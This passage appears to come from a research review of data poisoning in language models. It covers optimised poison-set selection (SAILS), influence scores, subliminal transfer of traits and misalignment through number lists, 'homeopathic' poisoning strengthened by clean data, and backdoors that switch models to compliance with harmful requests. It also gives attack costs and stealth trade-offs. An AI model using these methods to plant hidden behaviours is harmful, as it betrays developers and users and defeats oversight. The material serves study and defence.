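| Ye and colleagues | Preference for academic careers | 100% | Grade of 0.156, against 0.04–0.05 for the untrained generator |

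The optimised data had the weakest effect even though the model trained on nothing else. It was also the only data in the table required not to mention what it taught.

Optimisation would therefore most plausibly help an attacker by making the poisoned text harder to notice. The poems by Sun and colleagues contained the planted word or kind of word either once or five times, with fixed words in capital letters. Five mentions roughly doubled the success rate, from 26.0% to 57.7% for fixed words, but also made the poison easier to find. Optimised text might avoid this trade-off, but it may face a similar one if datasets whose effects are harder to predict also transfer less well to other models. In the collection by Ye and colleagues, 84% of the datasets whose effects language models predicted correctly also worked on all five other models, compared with 53% of those that every predictor got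 wrong. Careful writing can also make poison less conspicuous without gradients. Li and colleagues gave their examples a stealth score of 5.0, compared with 2.0 for a crude trigger at the start of the prompt, although the crude trigger usually had the higher success rate once 10% of the data was poisoned.

Using fewer examples would be a smaller gain, because visible attacks already need so few. Sun and colleagues used ten, and in a study that the UK AI Security Institute helped run, as few as 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pre-training. Datasets from Dataset Policy Gradient had about 150 examples, and nobody has tested smaller ones.

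Finer targeting might help where plain examples fail. When Sun and colleagues tried to make models include any name from a category of people, the success rate was only 12.7%, even with five names in each poisoned poem. The same approach with years reached 77.9%, and most of the years the models wrote had never appeared in the poison. Success also fell with output length, from 33.7% for 100-word texts to 11.4% for 1,000-word ones. An attacker could in principle use gradients to find examples that would help in these cases, but trial and error can also find them. In the tests with years, moving the planted word into the first fifth of each long example raised success from 13.2% to 45.6%. Each of their LoRA runs took about half an hour on one GPU, so an attacker could try all sixteen versions of the poison on a model in about eight hours.

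Gradient-based poison might also change more than the attacker intends, because a metric for one preference doesn't limit other changes. The poisoned poems rarely affected unrelated answers. But when Ye and colleagues checked the 540 refitted models for 18 behaviours, 96% of those that showed the intended one also showed at least one other, and the average was four. The datasets used to train those models came from the evolutionary search, so the rate for Dataset Policy Gradient is unknown. An attacker could make the metric penalise changes on unrelated prompts, but would have to know which changes to look for.

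## Why scoring examples one at a time can miss the strongest poison

An attacker who can plant only a few poisoned examples usually scores each candidate by its own effect on the trained model and picks the highest scorers. This treats the effect of a poison set as the sum of its members' effects. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) shows that this is convenient because influence-function estimates of the change in test loss are additive, so researchers can score each example once and add the scores to get the estimate for any group.

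Real training effects do not add up in this way. Two near-identical examples may each work well alone but add little to each other, while two others may be much stronger together than apart. Let $R(S)$ be the attack success rate after training on the poison set $S$. Then

$$R(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} b_{ij} + \cdots$$

Here $c$ is the success rate without poison, $a_i$ is the effect of example $i$ alone, and $b_{ij}$ is what a pair adds beyond its two separate effects. The examples in a pair are redundant if $b_{ij}$ is negative and complementary if it is positive. The remaining terms cover groups of three or more. An additive score keeps only the $a_i$.

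Suppose examples A, B and C raise the success rate by 20, 18 and 10 percentage points on their own, and the attacker can use two of them.

| Pair | Sum of separate effects | Interaction | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 38 | −15 | 23 |
| A and C | 30 | +12 | 42 |
| B and C | 28 | +5 | 33 |

Adding the scores would lead the attacker to A and B, the two best single examples and the worst pair. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, proved that such a choice can be worse than the best one by any amount, even when every $a_i$ is exactly right. (Their proof uses a score with no upper limit, whereas a success rate stops at 100%.)

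Redundancy has a simple mathematical source, which Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, worked out. If example $i$ shifts the model's weights by $u_i$, the target metric changes by about

$$\Delta\Phi \approx \sum_i \nabla\Phi^\top u_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} u_i^\top\, (\nabla^2\Phi)\, u_j$$

The first sum is ordinary influence, and the second depends on the curvature of the metric. Where $\Phi$ levels off as it rises, two examples that push the weights in the same direction have a negative interaction, so the second adds less than the first. When Heo and colleagues used this formula to choose instruction-tuning data for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks. Choosing by ordinary influence scores did worse than choosing at random.

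The formula still assumes that the combined shift is the sum of the individual shifts. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) corrects for how examples change each other's effect on the weights. This correction worked well for a simple linear classifier, but Heo and colleagues note that it does worse on non-linear models.

### Choosing whole poison sets

Muhamed and colleagues measured how much the success of a backdoor in Llama 3 8B depends on which set of examples is poisoned. In their first setting, a date phrase makes the model refuse ordinary requests. In the second, the same phrase makes it answer with a destructive computer command. In the third, a passphrase makes it agree to harmful requests. Within each setting, they kept the model, clean data, trigger, behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only which of 800 or 900 candidate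 prompts they poisoned. Success rates ranged from 3% to 80% across the three settings.

Nobody can test every set, because there are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose 9 prompts from 900, and each test requires fine-tuning a model. The researchers' method, SAILS, learns to predict the results:

1. Fine-tune the victim's model on each of 500 random poison sets and measure the results.
2. Train a small language model, the scorer, to predict the result from the text of a whole set.
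3. Use the scorer to rate 500,000 new sets.
4. Run real tests on ten of them, mostly the highest rated, then retrain the scorer with the new results and repeat.
5. Keep the set that did best in a real test.

The scorer predicts the fine-tuned model's loss on the planted response instead of the success rate. In the refusal setting, 82% of random sets had a success rate of zero, so the success rate gave the scorer little to learn from.

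The table shows results for small versions of the three settings, with two to five poisoned examples among 100 or 200 clean ones. A trial run means fine-tuning and testing one model. The influence method is the strongest that Muhamed and colleagues tried. It combines TRAK, which estimates influence from compressed gradients, with a measure of how similar each candidate is to the test prompts.

| Method | Trial runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
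|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets, average | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Best random set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Influence | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| Influence | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

Muhamed and colleagues emphasise a 30-point advantage over influence methods, but that figure compares 1,500 trial runs with 10. With equal numbers of runs, the advantage is 21 points, which is still large, and the influence method did no better on average than testing random sets and keeping the best. The 77% also slightly overstates the search's success, because it uses the most successful version in each setting. A single version that rates many random sets and tests the top few averaged 72%.

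A scorer trained on small runs could also choose sets for larger runs, which had five or nine poisoned examples among 900 to 1,000 clean ones. After about ten large trial runs, the chosen sets averaged 69%, while random search with the same total compute reached 52%.

SAILS only requires the ability to fine-tune and query the victim model, not access to its weights or gradients. The researchers used it through a fine-tuning API on Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion weights. With two poisoned examples and 200 clean ones, SAILS reached 72% after 200 trial runs. Random pairs averaged 16%, and the best of 200 random pairs reached 46%.

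The chosen sets were less reliable when conditions changed. On nine other models, the best of ten chosen sets beat the best of ten random sets on six models in two settings and on four in the third, often by small margins. The main experiments also used an unusual training procedure, with 50 or 100 passes through the data and every example in every batch. Doubling the clean data cut success to zero under that procedure, but with ordinary small batches, success still reached as much as 71% in some runs.

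### How much of the gap comes from interactions

Influence methods can also fail because they score individual examples inaccurately. Muhamed and colleagues compared TRAK's ranking of single examples with the examples' measured effects. The rank correlation was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for the command and −0.17 for compliance, so for compliance TRAK tended to rank weaker examples higher.

In one comparison in the refusal setting, the four examples with the best measured effects on their own gave a success rate of 49% together. Building a set one example at a time, and testing every possible addition at each step, gave 76%. Bad estimates of single examples cannot explain the 27-point difference, because the researchers measured each example's effect directly. Four copies of the best single example had a success rate of zero. The 76% set had prompts about astronomy, literature, proverbs and the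 news, which suggests that variety helps a backdoor work on unrelated prompts.

A simple penalty for choosing similar examples can recover some of the strength a poison loses when examples are scored one at a time. In the larger refusal setting, TRAK with this penalty reached 76%, close to the 80% for SAILS. In the command setting, it reached only 49%, compared with 69% for SAILS.

Interactions probably explain less of SAILS's advantage than this comparison suggests. One alternative scorer, a linear regression on the average of the examples' internal representations, is additive in its basic form, because a linear function of an average is a sum of separate contributions. Trained on about 500 trial runs, it chose slightly better sets than the default scorer for refusal and the command, and slightly worse ones for compliance. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using real training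 runs to learn what an example contributes on average as part of a set, rather than scoring it in isolation.

### Over-optimising the score

A flawed score can select weaker poison when it has more candidates to choose from. Muhamed and colleagues showed this with SmolLM, a model with 360 million weights, using two poisoned examples and 20 clean ones. When they enlarged the pool of candidate prompts from 900 to 50,000, the TRAK scores of the selected sets rose, but the success rate of the best among the top ten fell from 36% to 16%. Success with SAILS rose from 60% to 68%.

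The larger pool contained the smaller one, so every good set was still available. But it also contained many more examples that TRAK overrated, and a search for the highest scores selects those. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

The same thing happened when the researchers edited a poisoned example token by token to raise its TRAK score. The score roughly doubled. Success rose from 38% to 69% in the refusal setting but stayed between 9% and 13% in the other two. The edited text often became meaningless.

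Learned scorers have this weakness too. A search that tests the top 10 of 500,000 sets ends up among extremely rare cases, and there is only about a 1% chance that even one of 500 random training sets is that highly rated. SAILS limits the damage by testing its favourites. If $\hat{R}$ is the scorer's prediction and $\mathcal{A}$ is the shortlist of top-rated sets, then

$$R(S_{\text{best}}) - R(S_{\text{out}}) \le \big[R(S_{\text{best}}) - \hat{R}(S_{\text{best}})\big]_+ + \min_{S \in \mathcal{A}}\big[\hat{R}(S) - R(S)\big]_+$$

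The left side is the gap between the best set proposed and the best set tested, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term on the right is how far the scorer underrates the best set. The second is the smallest amount by which it overrates any set on the shortlist. In a shortlist of ten, the scorer can badly overrate nine sets without harming the result, as long as it is about right on the tenth and does not underrate the best set.

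Reinforcement learning optimises even more strongly against a score. The researchers trained a Llama model with GRPO to write pairs of prompts for poisoning SmolLM. When a fixed scorer supplied the reward, success levelled off at 28%. Retraining the scorer every five updates raised it to 56%. When the reward came from fine-tuning SmolLM on each pair, success peaked at 74%, but this took about 6,500 trial runs. SAILS reached 68% after about 370 runs.

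This last experiment used one reward per dataset, an approach that Thrush and colleagues judged intractable for their own tasks. It was practical here because each poison set had only two examples, which left little doubt about which text was responsible for the reward, and because each trial run took about a minute.

Cost is not much of a barrier at this scale. A small trial run on Llama 3 8B took about three minutes on one H200, a high-end GPU. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that a complete search with 1,500 runs takes about 76 GPU-hours and costs $75–150. Larger runs took about 40 minutes each, so it is useful to transfer a scorer from small runs. The researchers expect that models with 70 billion weights or more will need cheaper tests or better predictions.

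### Rewriting influential examples

An influence score estimates how a model's behaviour would change if an example counted slightly more, but a poisoner can also rewrite the example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares these options on the same examples. The researchers scored 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines questions that have no reliable answer. With the 1,600 highest-scoring examples and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, they tried deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the prompts and replacing the responses with statements saying that the model could not answer.

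Deleting or upweighting examples had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Changing more examples or using larger weights did not fix this. Rewriting examples worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after fine-tuning.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
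|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Individual scores thus predicted the effect of changing an example's weight poorly, but they worked well for choosing which responses to replace. In three of the four models, the lowest-scoring examples were the best ones to rewrite. Many of them were answers to questions that the model should have declined, so replacing those answers reversed what the examples taught.

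The method can also weaken a model's safety training. The researchers replaced responses with short statements of willingness to comply and tested OLMo2-7B on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Its safety score fell from 0.84 to 0.42 when they rewrote the highest-scoring examples, and to 0.63 when they rewrote random ones. On another set of harmful prompts, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting the highest-scoring ones, so selecting examples by score does not always make much difference.

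An attacker might not need the victim's model to select the examples. Rankings from OLMo2-1B generally beat random selection on the other three models, though by varying amounts. But the rewritten responses openly stated the behaviour and came from a small set of templates, so a reviewer would have a good chance of noticing them. The study also did not test whether a different combination of 1,600 examples would have worked better than the 1,600 top-ranked ones.

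### Interactions in Dataset Policy Gradient

Dataset Policy Gradient also gives each example its own score, but it computes the score with the rest of the dataset present. Suppose the target metric follows the formula for $R(S)$ up to the pairwise terms, with each $a_i$ multiplied by the example's weight $w_i$ and each $b_{ij}$ by $w_i w_j$. The reward, which is the metric's derivative with respect to $w_i$, is then

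$$r_i = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij}$$

The reward therefore includes the example's interactions with the rest of the dataset. If A, B and C from the earlier example were all present, their rewards would be 17, 8 and 27. C would rank first, although it is the weakest alone, because it complements the other two. B would rank last because it largely repeats A. An influence method that scored each example alone would rank B above C.

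This is still a first-order measure, so it describes a small change to one example while the others stay the same. If two near-duplicates are each worth 20 points alone but only 22 together, each gets a reward of 2, because that is all it adds to the other. Removing either one lowers the total by 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 22, even though their rewards sum to only 4. An update that made both less likely could therefore lose a useful effect. The opposite problem arises when two kinds of text work only in combination, because the first to appear in the dataset earns no reward.

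Recomputing the rewards for every update should correct some of these errors. If the generator drops both near-duplicates and later produces one of them again, that example will get a high reward. Recomputing also gives some protection against the problem TRAK had with the larger pool, because the scores change as the search exploits them. But $\Phi$ can still be the wrong target. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, it kept rising after the planted behaviour had begun to fade.

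The poor results from reweighting are another reason to be cautious about metagradients, which also measure the effect of changing an example's weight. Those results don't apply directly, though, because the reweighting scores used an approximation to the Hessian, while a metagradient is exact for the simulated training run.

No published experiment compares Dataset Policy Gradient with a method that selects whole sets, so it is unknown which would produce stronger poison for the same compute. An attacker could also combine the two approaches, as Muhamed and colleagues suggest, by writing poisoned examples with an optimisation method and then using SAILS to choose among sets of them. Datasets from a trained generator seem to vary in strength, since fewer than half of those Ye and colleagues drew passed their checks. Testing many small sets from one generator would probably find some much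 stronger than average.

### Testing against stronger poison

Evaluations of poisoning usually pick the poisoned examples at random. In the small Llama settings, random sets had an average success rate of 24%, while other sets of the same size from the same pool could reach 77%. Stopping random sets therefore shows only that a defence works against a weak attacker. Muhamed and colleagues argue that any claim about a model's vulnerability should state how much optimisation the attacker could do.

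Without SAILS, testers can still improve an attack with little effort by trying many random sets and keeping the strongest, which raised the average from 24% to 56%. The choice of target also matters. Xu and colleagues found wide variation between target images, and they recommend judging an attack by the hardest targets and having defenders give extra protection to the easiest ones.

SAILS selects sets only for attack success, so its sets could be easier to filter than random ones. Muhamed and colleagues did not test them against active defences, but they suggest penalising sets that a filter would catch. This would show how much success an attacker has to give up to avoid detection.

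## How harmless-looking examples pass on a behaviour, and how clean data changes the effect

The poisoned examples that SAILS chose openly paired a trigger with the planted response, so a reader could see what they taught. A model can also learn a behaviour from text that does not show it. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which one model trained on text that another model had written, without an optimiser.

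### Number lists that carry a preference

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every output that broke a strict format, leaving only numbers. Then they fine-tuned a student model, a fresh copy of the same model, on the lists and asked it about its favourite animal.

The students came to prefer owls. They named owls over 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, a summary of the version that *Nature* published in 2026. The control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt. The effect also appeared with other animals and trees, and when code replaced the numbers.

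Misalignment passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher model to write insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it write out its reasoning on mathematics problems. They kept only reasoning that was correct and appeared aligned. The student trained on this reasoning still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions on other subjects, while students of aligned teachers did not.

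To test whether the filters had missed something, the researchers asked language models to classify the data, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it picked up the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait.

Lists from GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to a student that was another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to a Qwen2.5 student. This is better evidence that the numbers have no owl-related meaning, because any capable model should have been able to pick that up. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. According to the press release on Nature Asia, favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and more complex ones may behave differently.

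### The argument from one small step

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. A version for squared error shows the idea. Suppose the teacher began with the student's weights $\theta_0$ and then moved by a small amount $\Delta$. For any input, let $J$ be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

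$$u = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta$$

and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

$$u \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher acquired its trait by taking a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

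For example, suppose a model has two weights, and $J = (1, 2)$ for an unrelated input. The teacher moved by $(3, -1)$, so its output on this input differs from the student's by 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student moves by $(0.1, 0.2)$. Its second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the squared distance between the two models falls from 10 to 9.85.

A student with different starting weights from the teacher has a different $J$, so the overlap can have either sign. This fits the failure to transfer between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5. But the *Nature* version reports some transfer between small digit classifiers with different starting weights, so shared starting weights may not be necessary.

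The theorem guarantees little, though, because it covers only one small step and allows that step to make no progress. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl teacher, which had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. Cloud and colleagues found a case closer to the theorem, in which a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits by training on a teacher's other outputs, without any images of digits or the teacher's scores for the ten classes.

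### A direction in the model's activations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that does cover prompted teachers. Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from its input to its output. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to the activations, pushes the model's behaviour towards some trait. The researchers measured how much a trait prompt shifts the activations $h$ on average:

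$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before the user's request $x$. They measured the student's vector the same way, as the average shift caused by fine-tuning. During training, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's.

Alignment alone doesn't show that the vector causes anything, so they tested what happened when they removed or added it. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its number lists, students picked up almost none of the trait. When they added the vector to a model with no trait prompt, its lists passed the trait on. In a trained student, undoing the shift along its vector removed over half of the trait. So the vector seems to explain most but not all of the effect.

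This account also predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.75 between how well the vector alone could make Qwen2.5-7B name an animal and how often a trained student named it. The vector scored zero for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and no student learned to prefer them. An attacker using this channel therefore could not count on every trait passing.

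This account predicts that the behaviour mostly won't pass to other model families. A steering vector has some effects that relate to its meaning, such as more talk of cats, and others that are accidental and specific to one model, such as slightly different odds for certain digits. Filtering removes the first kind and leaves the second, which another family doesn't share. Blank and colleagues tested this by measuring whether steering Qwen or OLMo, a model from another developer, made each model's text easier to predict. The vectors mostly helped predict text from the model they came from, and OLMo's made Qwen's number lists harder to predict. This evidence is indirect because the test didn't involve training one family on the other's lists.

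The victim's training method also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Blank and colleagues got the effect in three models of 7 or 8 billion weights with LoRA and Adam, but not with full fine-tuning. Plain SGD also failed, even when it fitted the number lists about as well as Adam, because a few LoRA weights with very large gradients masked the faint signal. The paper's title slightly overstates the dependence on LoRA, because in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues saw a Gemma model with 4 billion weights pick up a hidden trait under full fine-tuning too, although in most runs the trait disappeared in later epochs.

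Passing on a behaviour this way also takes a lot of text. Blank and colleagues used 10,000 number lists per student, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples. The paper treats the student's task as recovering the teacher's vector from noisy measurements, where an error too small to notice in one gradient can dominate the final result.

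### Effects that cross model families

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from a regularity in how language models respond to system prompts. The log-probability of a response is roughly a dot product of two vectors, one for the system prompt $s$ and one for the user's prompt $x$ with the response $y$:

$$\log p(y \mid s, x) \approx \psi(s) \cdot \phi(x, y)$$

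Their method, logit-linear selection, writes no new text. It picks examples from an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt comes with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. To plant the behaviour that a system prompt $s^\star$ would cause, it scores each pair by how much that prompt widens the gap between the two responses:

$$w = \Big[\log \frac{p(y^+ \mid s^\star, x)}{p(y^- \mid s^\star, x)}\Big] - \Big[\log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}\Big]$$

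Suppose the system prompt raises the probability of the preferred response from 10% to 12% and does not change the probability of the other. The score is then about 0.18. Nobody reading the pair would notice anything, and it may have no visible connection with the behaviour. But if an attacker keeps only the highest-scoring pairs, they all push the model in a similar direction, and training on them makes the model act somewhat as if it had received $s^\star$.

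If different models have similar vectors $\phi$ for the same text, a selection made with one model should work on another. This seems to hold for this kind of data, although the steering account predicts the opposite for number lists. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effects of logit-linear selection transfer to different student models, unlike those of classical subliminal learning.

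The two accounts are probably compatible. Both describe a system prompt's effect as a direction that training can copy, and they differ mainly in the data. A list of numbers has almost no meaning, so whatever signal remains is specific to one model, while ordinary sentences keep faint associations that most models learned from similar human text.

*Subliminal Learning Across Models* supports this reading. Its authors fine-tuned Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models on normal-looking answers from a teacher with a hidden liking for a leader, place or religion, and all three developed the preference. They say themselves that the method is not strictly subliminal, because the answers still have associations with the subject. It also missed sometimes, and pro-Stalin data could produce a model that loved Lenin. A precise hidden code would be unlikely to fail in that way, but loose associations easily could.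 (Phantom Transfer, a poisoning attack built on subliminal learning, also works across families.)

An attacker who uses text without any meaning gives a reader nothing to find, but needs to know which base model the victim uses. Text with faint associations reaches more victims, but it gives a careful reader slightly more evidence.

Logit-linear selection was less dependable in ordinary fine-tuning, which has no rejected responses. Ye and colleagues used it to pick 150 of 50,000 examples for each of their eight behaviours, and only four of the eight datasets passed their checks. They note that it was designed for preference data. They also found that methods based on subliminal learning were better at instilling preferences than more open-ended behaviours, such as threatening the user.

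### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Thousands of examples seems like a lot for an attacker to slip into a dataset, and backdoors that show their behaviour openly need far fewer. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents in their pre-training experiments, which covered 72 models trained from scratch. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

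Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured how much perplexity rose when they added the trigger to a prompt, and regarded a rise of 50 as visible damage. The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work with 100.

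Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, however many poisoned examples each step contains.

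These results don't establish 250 as a universal figure. Both pre-training backdoors were simple, and the researchers did not test whether either backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. More complex behaviours may need more examples.

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues matched every harmful question that had the trigger and a compliant answer with one that lacked the trigger and was refused. The model therefore always had examples that showed what the trigger changed.

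### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found a poison that works only with such contrast. They instructed a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 number lists for prompts in which the user gave a particular first name, the trigger. The lists contained no German. The same model, without the instruction, wrote clean lists for users who gave other names or none. The researchers then fine-tuned student models and asked them everyday questions, with and without the trigger name.

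| Training data | German answers to the trigger name |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists, trained for as many steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |
| 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 18% |
| 400 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 0% |

Without clean data the attack failed completely, but with it the attack succeeded on most prompts, while the students still answered other users in English. The second row rules out extra training, the simplest explanation for the mixture's success. The researchers call the effect homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that dilution strengthens a remedy.

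They also held the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned fraction. The rate of German answers was zero when all the lists were clean and when all were poisoned, and it peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned. The same mixture gave 37% in a second set of runs, so the overall rise and fall is more reliable than the exact peak rate.

The poison works only when at least some of the clean examples resemble it. In a test with 10,000 poisoned lists and 20,000 clean examples, students gave 34% of their answers in German when the clean examples were number lists, and none when they were general instructions and responses. When the clean examples were half lists and half general data, the figure was 28% or 10%, depending on who had written the general responses. The poison also depends on its trigger, since no student answered in German when the researchers deleted the names from every prompt.

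Too much clean data can still weaken the attack. With 500 poisoned lists and a batch size of 128, students did worse once batches averaged less than one poisoned list. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the attack kept working at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 lists.

The effect is not limited to subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples answered requests for a bird species with names that went out of use long ago, which can lead a model to answer other questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century. With 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B did so in 8% of its answers to the trigger name. Adding 20,000 clean examples with bird names still in use raised this to 72%. The second figure is probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. The researchers checked 220 answers by a Gemma model that the judge had counted and found a coherent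 nineteenth-century persona in only about 56%.

In the most worrying case, which had the smallest effect, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming a test under a system prompt that asked it to. Researchers use such prompts to keep bad behaviour in the training data from spreading. Trained on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. The rate rose to 15.7% when four fifths of the data were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt.

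### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that has only two features. One is the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the other is the trigger. Poisoned examples have both, so training cannot tell which one the trait belongs to. It has to divide the credit, with a share $\alpha$ for the task and a share $\beta$ for the trigger. One can write their model as minimising

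$$n_p(1-\alpha-\beta)^2 + q\,n_c\,\alpha^2 + a\,\alpha^2 + c\,\beta^2$$

The first term rewards fitting the $n_p$ poisoned examples. The second penalises tying the trait to the task, because the $n_c$ clean examples show the task without the trait. The variable $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The last two terms represent fine-tuning's tendency to stay close to the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$. The task takes up nearly the whole prompt and response, while the trigger is a single name, so tying the trait to the task requires a smaller change in the model than tying it to the trigger.

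An everyday question with the trigger name contains the trigger but not the task, so the student's answer depends only on $\beta$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}} \qquad\qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{a + q\,n_c}\,\beta$$

The table shows the result for 5,000 poisoned lists, with Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$) and perfectly matching clean lists ($q = 1$).

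| Clean lists | Credit to the task, α | Credit to the trigger, β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean lists, the student learns something from the poison but ties nearly all of it to writing number lists, where German never comes up. When the data includes clean lists, that association would make the student fit them less well, so it ties what it learns to the name instead. Adding more poison doesn't have the same effect. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, $\beta$ is still 0.03.

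The 0.76 in the last row is close to the measured 72%, but this means little because nobody fitted the constants to the data. The model also wrongly predicts a gradual decline as the amount of poison falls. It puts $\beta$ at 0.21 for 400 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones, but the real students gave no German answers. It also predicts that poison alone can never have much effect, yet a Gemma model trained only on 200,000 poisoned lists answered the trigger name in German every time. The model is more useful for explaining why clean data can help than for estimating how much.

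### Testing examples in isolation

A developer who distrusts part of a dataset might fine-tune a trial model on that part alone and look for bad behaviour. That test would have missed the 5,000 poisoned lists, even if the tester had guessed the trigger. The developer could then complete the attack by adding their own clean data. The attacker would not have to supply the clean examples, only expect the developer to have plenty of similar ones.

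Scoring examples one at a time has the same weakness. A trial training run on the full mixture would produce the backdoor, but the tester would need the trigger to detect it, since the student models behaved normally with every other name.

Clean data can also weaken a backdoor when it comes in a later stage of training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusals gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Further training on clean preference data cut that rate to nearly zero.

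The backdoor was still partly there. In one common form of preference training, an attacker who could poison only the preference data needed to tamper with 2% of it to succeed every time. If the attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the earlier refusals, poisoning 1% or less of the preference data was enough for a success rate near 100%. In another form, poisoning 5% of the preference data achieved little by itself but brought the backdoor back when the fine-tuning data was also poisoned. Testing either stage alone would have underestimated the risk.

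### What an optimiser might find

Thrush and colleagues cite subliminal learning as one reason to ask how finely training text can control a model. Subliminal learning shows that harmless-looking text can pass on a trait, at least for some traits and some pairs of models. The teacher model's lists are not optimised for their effect on the student, and each carries only a weak signal. A generator rewarded for each example might find text with a stronger signal, so fewer examples would be needed. The QR code in GPT-2's weights shows that Dataset Policy Gradient can find readable text with an invisible effect when the target is a pattern of weights.

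The evidence does not establish that behaviours pass through a hidden signal. The preference for academic careers that Ye and colleagues planted may have passed through ordinary associations instead, because their list of forbidden words still allowed related words. Training models from several families on the same data could help distinguish the two explanations, since a signal peculiar to one model should fade in the others, while associations should mostly survive. Ye and colleagues ran such tests, but their pooled transfer rate cannot settle the question.

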